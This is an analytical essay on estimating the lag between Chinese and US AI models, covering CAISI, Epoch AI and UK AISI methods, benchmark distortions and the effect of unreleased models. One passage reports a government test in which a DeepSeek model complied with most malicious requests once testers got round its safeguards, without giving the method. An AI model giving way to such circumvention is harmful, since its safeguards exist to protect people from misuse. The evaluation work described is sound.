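CAISI then converts θ to a scale like Elo, the rating system used in chess. In the V4 evaluation, 200 points mean a threefold increase in the odds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a later Moonshot model, equates 400 points with a tenfold increase, which is the same scale apart from rounding.

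GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 1260 − 800 = 460 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4's are 1 to 14, which means V4 solves it about 7% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 succeeds about 39% of the time, and on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 succeeds 88% of the time. The same lead in points can therefore produce a very large difference in success rates on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks, which is partly why the mathematics scores in the table are so close.

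The 7% is not V4's general success rate compared with GPT-5.5's. Even on the cyber benchmark, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% overall and V4 scored 32%, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times V4's. A benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and both models tend to solve the easiest and fail the hardest, which brings their average scores closer together.

The formula also assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything. V4 doesn't fit this assumption well, because it scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall but beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics competitions. Its score of 800 averages near-frontier mathematics and much weaker cyber skills, so the score matters little to a user who needs only one of these. CAISI says it chose this version of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well.

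### Reading the lag from the chart

CAISI plots each model on a chart, with release date along the bottom and combined score up the side. It fits one straight trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' results at the same score. V4, released in April 2026, is level with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag is about eight months. CAISI adds that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly this much.

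The 460 points are the vertical distance on the same chart between V4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on the day V4 became available. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about half a month at that rate, so sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty about the lag.

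In the chart's caption, CAISI describes the models as the most capable "publicly released" ones, so the eight months are a public lag. The internal lag, the time between when each side first had the capability internally, could be longer or shorter. People who repeat CAISI's finding as "China is eight months behind" usually leave out this distinction.

### Two months or eight

CAISI also looked at the benchmark results that DeepSeek chose to publish. On those, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both comparisons use the same model and release date, so the entire difference between two months and eight comes from the testing. V4 did worst on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the cyber challenges, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

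CAISI had committed to its overall suite in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well. This is an advantage over a developer's own selection, but the suite could still favor American models, because a tester can commit in advance to tests that happen to suit them.

A harder objection to answer is that outsiders can't check the private tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and had only promised a detailed description when it published the results, so outsiders couldn't look for faulty tasks or judge whether some models had an unfair advantage. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. Leaving out the private tests shows how much the result depends on trust. Without PortBench, GPT-5.5's lead in the simple average over domains falls from 20 percentage points to 17. Without ARC-AGI-2 as well, it falls to 13, and most of what remains comes from the cyber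 benchmark, which CAISI also developed, using challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. A sceptic could reasonably put the lag below eight months, but would still have to explain the cyber result.

DeepSeek estimates a larger gap than the one CAISI derived from DeepSeek's data. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company writes that V4 beats GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this it infers that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months. V4 beat models that were four or five months old and narrowly trailed models that were about two months old, so DeepSeek could have claimed a slightly smaller gap. On agentic tasks, DeepSeek's internal tests placed V4 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

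ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported DeepSeek's range of three to six months in *DeepSeek V4* and added that the gap "feels further". CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, thought the range broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. The two figures are close, but they don't confirm each other, because DeepSeek was describing one model's reasoning scores and the seven months are an average over several years.

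### Epoch AI's average

The seven-month figure, which Yusuf Mahmood cited to Congress, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into this index and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It then calculates a lag for every day since 2023 on which it has scores for both countries. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Over all these days, up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

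Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. The 14 months run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when the first Chinese model matched it. That model was apparently DeepSeek-V2. It scores 125.5 in Epoch AI's list, against 125.8 for GPT-4, so it counts as a match only because of the one-point rule.

The one-point rule still affected the lag at the end of 2025. The best Chinese model then was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had 146.8, just too far ahead to count as equal, so the lag ran from April and had reached eight and a half months. If Epoch had allowed a two-point difference, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and the lag would have run from June, when OpenAI released the stronger o3-pro, making it less than seven months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max was about 13 points wide, so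 the data can't really support a distinction between one point and two.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate, this time comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. Epoch found that the best open model was four months behind on average from January to May, but it used a more generous rule than before. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months.

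A third method divides the average difference in scores by the frontier's rate of improvement. The average difference was 8 points, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a gap of about seven months. The same set of scores therefore gives four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

Epoch found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in April 2024. At the old pace, 8 points would have taken more than a year. If China stays seven months behind while the frontier speeds up, the difference in capability grows.

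### UK AISI's range for cyber

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, has estimated the gap only for cyber capabilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

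Both ends of the range come from GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests.

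These results support CAISI's finding that V4 is weaker in cyber than DeepSeek's report suggests, and they come from a different team using different tasks. But they are not fully independent, because the two institutes work together and UK AISI also wrote its own tests.

UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether future open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that the American models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The same caution applies to every estimate of this kind. If a Chinese model in June matches the US level of February, the lag is four months, but Chinese models could take more or less than four months to reach the US level of June.

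### Which differences come from the method

The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | Lag in months | Models compared | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 8 | V4 Pro and the US frontier | Five domains, partly private |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | About 2 | V4 Pro and the US frontier | DeepSeek's selection |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 | V4 Pro and the frontier | Standard reasoning benchmarks |
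| Epoch AI | 7 on average | Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI |
| Epoch AI | 4, or 6 with a stricter rule | Best open and closed models, early 2026 | ECI |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 | Leading open models and the closed frontier | Cyber only |

Differences in method explain why the figures for V4 vary and why Epoch gives both four and six months. The choice of models explains a smaller part of the spread. On the same short tasks from UK AISI, for example, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 was five.

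Epoch's estimate of seven months and CAISI's of eight are close partly by luck. Epoch's average includes the long wait for a Chinese match to GPT-4, while CAISI's figure describes the spring of 2026. Epoch's more recent estimate is lower than CAISI's even under the stricter rule. Epoch says its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their most capable models. An analyst could defend any single figure from about four to eight months for the public lag in the first half of 2026, and I would be suspicious of a narrower range.

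### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newest figures are less rigorous. In September, Huxiu (2026) published a Chinese translation of a CNAS report that put China three to 12 months behind. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure, like the 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index that Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, is a difference in scores and can't be compared with a lag in months.

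In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast that American restrictions could widen the gap to up to nine months. Two days later, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) described the US lead as stretching from between three and six months to nine. Because Ahmed's figure is a forecast, the difference between it and CAISI's eight months shouldn't be read as a measured increase.

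The pessimism about Chinese AI progress comes from reporting on release schedules. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5. One reason was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

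Longer intervals between releases would raise the lag if analysts calculate it day by day, as Epoch does. Suppose there is only one Chinese company, and each of its models is five months behind at release. If it releases a model every six months, the lag rises from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag rises to 17 months and averages 11. In practice, other Chinese companies would release models during some of the wait. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says the model performs as well as others three or four times its size.

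Z.ai does not seem to be holding back a finished GLM-5.5. The company had hoped to finish training it by the end of the year, and one of The Business Times' sources thought the new chip rule could delay the launch into 2027.

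## How public benchmarks distort the comparison

The lags in the previous section all start from benchmark scores, which can mislead even before they are converted into months. In July 2026, commentators' estimates of the lag based on one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranged from a few weeks to about half a year, mainly because they looked at different tests. Benchmark distortions often make Chinese models seem closer to the frontier than they are, but some make them seem further behind.

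### The developer's choice of tests

Developers choose which test results to publish, and they have little reason to include tests on which their model does badly. The table shows some of K3's results, in per cent, from the long list in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
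|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| HLE-Full, no tools (knowledge) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE (coding) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (coding) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

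Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3 at launch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), counts 12 vision tests, 12 of agentic work, eight of coding and three of knowledge and reasoning. None covered cyber, biology or chemistry, and they included little serious mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

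A developer's choice of benchmarks flatters its own model, so a Chinese developer's choice makes the gap with American models look smaller. The estimated gap for DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two months or eight, depending on the tests chosen. But a missing test doesn't prove a weakness. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, though cyber was one of the model's better subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American model about six months older in overall ability, but one only four months older in cyber ability.

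Governments choose tests too. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

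Only 13 of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That matters to potential users, but it doesn't measure how far DeepSeek trailed in ability. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI tested no other Chinese company, so at most it measured DeepSeek's lag rather than China's.

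### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, which inflates its score. Public benchmarks can easily end up in training data by accident. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, consists of real software problems from 12 popular code repositories on GitHub, where the programmers' fixes are also public.

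One way to look for contamination is to compare a public test with a private one in the same field. CAISI did this in its GLM-5.2 report, using PortBench as the private test.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
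| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Opus 4.8, an American model, drops almost as far as the Chinese models, so these drops aren't strong evidence of contamination. Anthropic's training data may have been contaminated as well, or the two tests may measure different skills, since repairing a fault in an existing program is a different job from rewriting the whole program in another language. The table can't separate these explanations. A better check would be to write new problems of exactly the same kind as the old ones and see which models' scores fall.

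Chinese models sometimes do well on private tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks in AA-Briefcase private and grades the analysis and presentation in a model's work. Kimi K3 came second, behind Fable 5. For analysis alone, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1,754 and Fable 5 at 1,744, which is practically a tie.

### Training toward known tests

A developer that knows what kinds of questions a benchmark contains can raise its score without seeing the questions themselves. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could work for a well-known chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models, and most were hacking puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A developer could buy or generate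 thousands of similar exercises and train on them. Each task is about 7% of the 14, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the result.

Training a model for the types of tasks in a benchmark does make it better at those tasks, so it isn't quite cheating, but it's a mistake to treat the score as a measure of general ability. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much if developers know the type of task. American companies train this way too, and OpenAI has been open about training its Codex models for the relevant skills. Whether the distortion favors Chinese or American models depends on which country's companies do more of it.

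There is some indirect evidence that Chinese companies train toward visible tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. The blogger scaling01 extended the two trends and projected that China would overtake the United States in late 2027. The same extrapolation on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on a wider mix of tests, showed no crossover. scaling01 lists training toward visible tests as one possible explanation for the difference, along with distillation and the fact that catching up is easier than leading.

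Longer tasks may be harder to prepare for. UK AISI found a larger gap between open and proprietary models on long simulated attacks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) took this as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than proprietary ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models, though the test result came from a government institute.

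### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. In the GLM-5.2 report, all five models in the table above scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics competitions. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one competition by less than three percentage points, or fewer than two of its 58 problems. An analyst who looked only at these results might conclude that China had caught up in mathematics.

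Models that score about the same on one benchmark can differ widely on a harder one. On GPQA Diamond, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

Saturation is also the main reason a gap in percentage points can be a poor guide to the gap in months. Suppose two models score 50% and 52.7% on a test whose tasks are all equally hard. The odds of success are 1 to 1 for the weaker model and 1.11 to 1 for the stronger, a difference of about 19 points on CAISI's scale. Now suppose they score 97% and 99.7%. The odds are 32 to 1 and 332 to 1, a difference of about 405 points. The American frontier was recently rising by about 54 points a month on that scale, so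 the same 2.7 percentage points would mean a lag of less than two weeks in the first case and seven and a half months in the second.

China Daily reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best US model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March, and called the gap "effectively closed". The newspaper doesn't name the test. The Index's 2025 edition made the same comparison using ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The 2.7% figure probably also comes from Arena ratings, since the newspaper adds that models from the two countries had traded places at the top of rankings.

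If so, the 2.7% is a difference in ratings, not in the share of problems solved. Arena ratings work like chess ratings. For a model rated around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of the votes between the two models. The percentage itself means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes.

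Arena has no maximum rating, but easy questions from voters can still limit how far apart two models score. If someone asks for a polite email and both models write a good one, the vote depends on taste. One model could be far better at research mathematics and hardly gain from it in the ranking. A lead of 2.7% could therefore reflect a lag of a few weeks or many months, and an analyst would need other tests to tell which.

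The same article also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's March figure was already below that supposed record low, so the two organisations can't have been measuring the same thing.

### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model with a better set-up scores higher without being more capable. Z.ai supplies a short prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to format its answers to mathematics problems, and CAISI found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between the leading models on a saturated test.

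Moonshot ran K3 on many coding tests with its own agent program, Kimi Code, and took other models' scores from runs with different programs. In the cases where Moonshot gives both results, using Kimi Code gave K3 little or no advantage. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3% with a standard alternative, and on Moonshot's in-house coding test it did slightly better with Anthropic's program than with Kimi Code. Small differences can still decide which model comes first. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp using a method that compresses its notes during long searches, but 90.4% without it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

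The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, objected that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol would. The objection is only partly fair, since Moonshot AI lists both of those models at maximum effort too, but one model's maximum may be much more expensive than another's. On AA-Briefcase, K3 averaged 83 turns and nearly an hour per task, compared with 67 turns for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. K3's efficiency evidently depends on the work, though, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost slightly less per task than Sol on the broader Intelligence Index.

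When a government tests a foreign model, the results may instead be biased against it. The government's staff probably know American models better and will get better results from them. CAISI took the same precautions against this with GLM-5.2 as it had with V4, including using the developer's recommended settings.

### Refusals

American developers put safeguards on their models that block requests that look dangerous, especially in cyber and biology. In a test, a blocked request usually counts as a failure. Fable 5 also has a fallback that passes some requests to a weaker model, so part of its score may come from that model's answers. Blocked requests and the fallback both make American models look less capable than they are.

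The notes to Moonshot's results show how large the effect can be. Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks and scored 35%, seven points below K3. If it failed every task that triggered a fallback, it solved 54% of the others. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks and scored 64.8% against K3's 72.9%. If each refusal counted as a failure, Sol solved about 74% of the tasks it attempted. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing these counts, because without them both results would look like clear wins for K3. The problem can be worse in biology, where Fable refused most requests on one test of long computational problems, according to thezvi.

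Whether to count refusals depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for their company should count them, because the model will also refuse requests in use, but someone comparing what two countries can build should not. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, which left only the refusals that developers had trained into the models.

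### The reception of Kimi K3

All of these distortions appeared in the week after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledged that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5 on four tasks that involved speeding up code for AI chips. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) repeated this narrower comparison as if it applied to the models in general.

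People in Washington focused on Arena's ranking for front-end code (the visible part of websites), where K3 took first place. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called this "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* also relied heavily on Arena. K3 was rated 1,679 and Fable 5 was rated 1,631, a 48-point gap that means voters would prefer K3's web page to Fable 5's about 57 times in 100.

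Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, made the strongest claim in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

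An estimate of weeks could come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where K3 came third, above Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5. Anthropic had launched those models 49 and 37 days before K3, so scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index. scaling01 also calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3 using a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had a wide margin of error and rested on a handful of tests, including FrontierMath. Fedasiuk's verdict is defensible for the agentic and coding work that dominates the first index, but it doesn't hold for mathematics and seems too generous for frontier AI as a whole.

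Most specialists who wrote at length that month took a position in between. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine, and thezvi's median guess was six months.

### The cyber test and its limits

On 23 July, a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3 in cybersecurity, the most prominent subject missing from Moonshot's list. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

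The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20. On the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2 and V4, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four released closed models had completed it before, and the most reliable of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

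These results are hard to reconcile with a gap of only a few weeks in cyber, but they have several limits. The institutes called the test preliminary. They could run only some of their evaluations because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders. The American models also ran without their outer safeguards, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them.

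How far behind K3 appears also depends on which American model it is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. K3's 32% is 25 points below Mythos Preview but only six below Opus 4.8, which it had beaten on most of Moonshot's own tests. The set-ups may not have been identical, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier report. Still, K3 seems to have been moderately behind a good American model in cyber and very far behind the best ones. The institutes did not convert the difference into months.

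Other outside tests of K3 were mixed. It came second to Fable 5 on a debating benchmark. On a private cyber test, it scored a tier below Sol and about level with GPT-5.5, and one security researcher complained that it did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his team's benchmarks. thezvi collected these results within days of the launch, when few people had access to the model. Together with the FrontierMath score, they suggest that K3 is close to the frontier in everyday professional work and much further from it on the hardest technical problems. K3 may be weak in cyber because Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's safeguards would have kept free of advanced hacking.

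The same disagreement has arisen over K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an American model on the Progress Index within 93 days. K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

### What better testing can remove

A government could correct most of these distortions without access to unreleased models, though it would need money and skilled staff. It can commit to a broad set of tests in advance, so that the comparison doesn't depend on which results developers choose to publish. It can write new questions, which prevents contamination as long as they stay private. It can replace saturated tests with harder ones and report odds as well as percentages. It can also give every model the same budget, try each model with several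 agent programs, and publish its best result.

Over time, a private test may become less private for American companies than for Chinese ones. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai and DeepSeek never saw the questions. It reached the American models through online services, so the questions passed through computers it didn't control. The government would need contracts or secure facilities to keep the questions private.

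Training toward known kinds of task is harder to deal with. Testers can change the tasks often and favour long, realistic ones, but developers will always train for the work their customers pay for, and a good test of useful work will resemble that work. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to web design, preferably before seeing the scores, because that can't be settled by testing.

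Refusals are the only distortion a government can't remove without help from American companies. CAISI needed versions of released models with the safeguards off, which only the developers could provide. If a company withdrew that access, CAISI would again have to count refusals by that company's models as failures.

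## How unreleased models change the gap

Better tests would make estimates of the public lag more precise, but they wouldn't show when either country first had a capability, because a release date marks only the day outsiders could first try the model. An analyst needs the internal lag to find out how far apart the laboratories are.

### From the public lag to the internal lag

Suppose an American company reaches some level of capability on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. A Chinese company reaches the same level on 1 December and releases it a month later, on 1 January. The public lag runs from May to January, which is eight months. The internal lag runs from January to December, which is 11. The two figures differ because the American company waited four months to release its model and the Chinese company waited one:

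internal lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay

In the example, the gap is 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months. The eight months match CAISI's figure for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but the four-month and one-month delays are illustrative.

If both countries held every model back for the same length of time, say a year, the public lag would still equal the actual lag. To correct the public lag, an analyst therefore needs only the difference between the two delays, which may be easier to estimate than either delay alone.

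Each delay in the formula is the time between a country's first company reaching a level and any of its companies releasing a model at that level. Competition between companies tends to shorten it. If Anthropic reaches a level in January and keeps the model to itself, while OpenAI reaches the same level in March and releases its model in April, the US delay is three months, even if Anthropic waits longer. Competition limits the delay this way only while the second company is close behind the first.

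### A false catch-up

If the American delay changes over time, China can seem to catch up when it hasn't. The numbers in this table are invented and are in months.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Public lag | 8 | 3 |
| US release delay | 2 | 7 |
| Chinese release delay | 1 | 1 |
| Internal lag | 9 | 9 |

American companies had started waiting five months longer before releasing their models, and Chinese developers were as far behind as ever. Someone who followed only the releases would wrongly conclude that the Chinese developers had made up five months.

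The public lag can be negative. Suppose an American company reaches a level in March and releases it in September, while a Chinese company reaches it in June and releases it in July. The Chinese company releases two months earlier, so the public lag is −2 months, but the internal lag is −2 + 6 − 1 = 3 months in America's favour. Outsiders couldn't calculate even the public lag until September, because no released American model would be as good as the Chinese one before then.

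### Only the matched model's delay counts

The US delay in the formula is for the American model that the Chinese one has matched. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, so its internal lag depends on how long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025, not on what OpenAI had unreleased when V4 Pro came out in April 2026.

Counting unreleased American models does not necessarily lengthen the measured lag, although people often cite them as proof that the real lag must be much longer. scaling01 compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. K3 was so far below Mythos on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that including Mythos did not change the lag.

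Mythos does matter for estimating how long China will take to match today's best American model, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. Extending the trend among leading Chinese models, the blogger projected in July that one would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with an uncertainty range of about nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026. The lag also depends on the starting date. If a Chinese model matched Mythos on 31 December, the lag would be just under nine months from the April announcement, but just over ten from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version.

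Analysts can often work out the delay between training and release for an older model because its developers eventually talk about it, though what they disclose may be vague. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. He did not make clear whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. The delay would be two to five months for the June version and six to nine months for the October version.

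Developers may have disclosed nothing about the history of their newest models. When the public lag is eight months, the developer of the matched American model has had eight months since release to disclose something, but when the lag is one month, it has had only one. The correction for unreleased models is therefore least known when the public gap is smallest, which is also when it matters most. Leaving aside the Chinese delay, an unknown US delay of two to six months turns a public lag of eight months into 10 to 14 months, and a public lag of one month into three to seven.

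### How long American companies have waited

The table collects the better-documented American cases.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | By November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | By 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | By July 2025 | Later than GPT-5 | Several months at least |
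| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | About 3½ months |

The internal dates mark different stages, so the delays aren't strictly comparable. The first two come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For GPT-4, the date is the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI still had to refine the model after that, so seven months probably overstates the delay. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the date refers to a forerunner known as Q*, which may have been much weaker than the released model.

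GPT-4 shows how large the correction can be. Epoch AI estimates that the first Chinese model to match it came out 14 months after its release. Adding the seven months OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it gives an internal lag of 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer held its own model.

Outsiders could have made the correction for o3 at the time. Epoch AI lists both the date OpenAI announced the model and the date it released it. At the end of 2025, Epoch measured China's lag from o3's release and got eight and a half months. Measuring from the announcement would have given more than 12 months. The model released in April 2025 was not necessarily identical to the one announced in December 2024, but public information was enough to show that the capability existed before the release.

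Buck thinks long release delays have mostly ended. Competition has pushed companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, and OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. Buck estimates that working inside a frontier company would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median. That figure covers safety research and company gossip as well as capabilities, and an employee sees only one company's secrets, so it doesn't measure the release delay itself. But it suggests that insiders are months, not years, ahead of a well-connected outsider.

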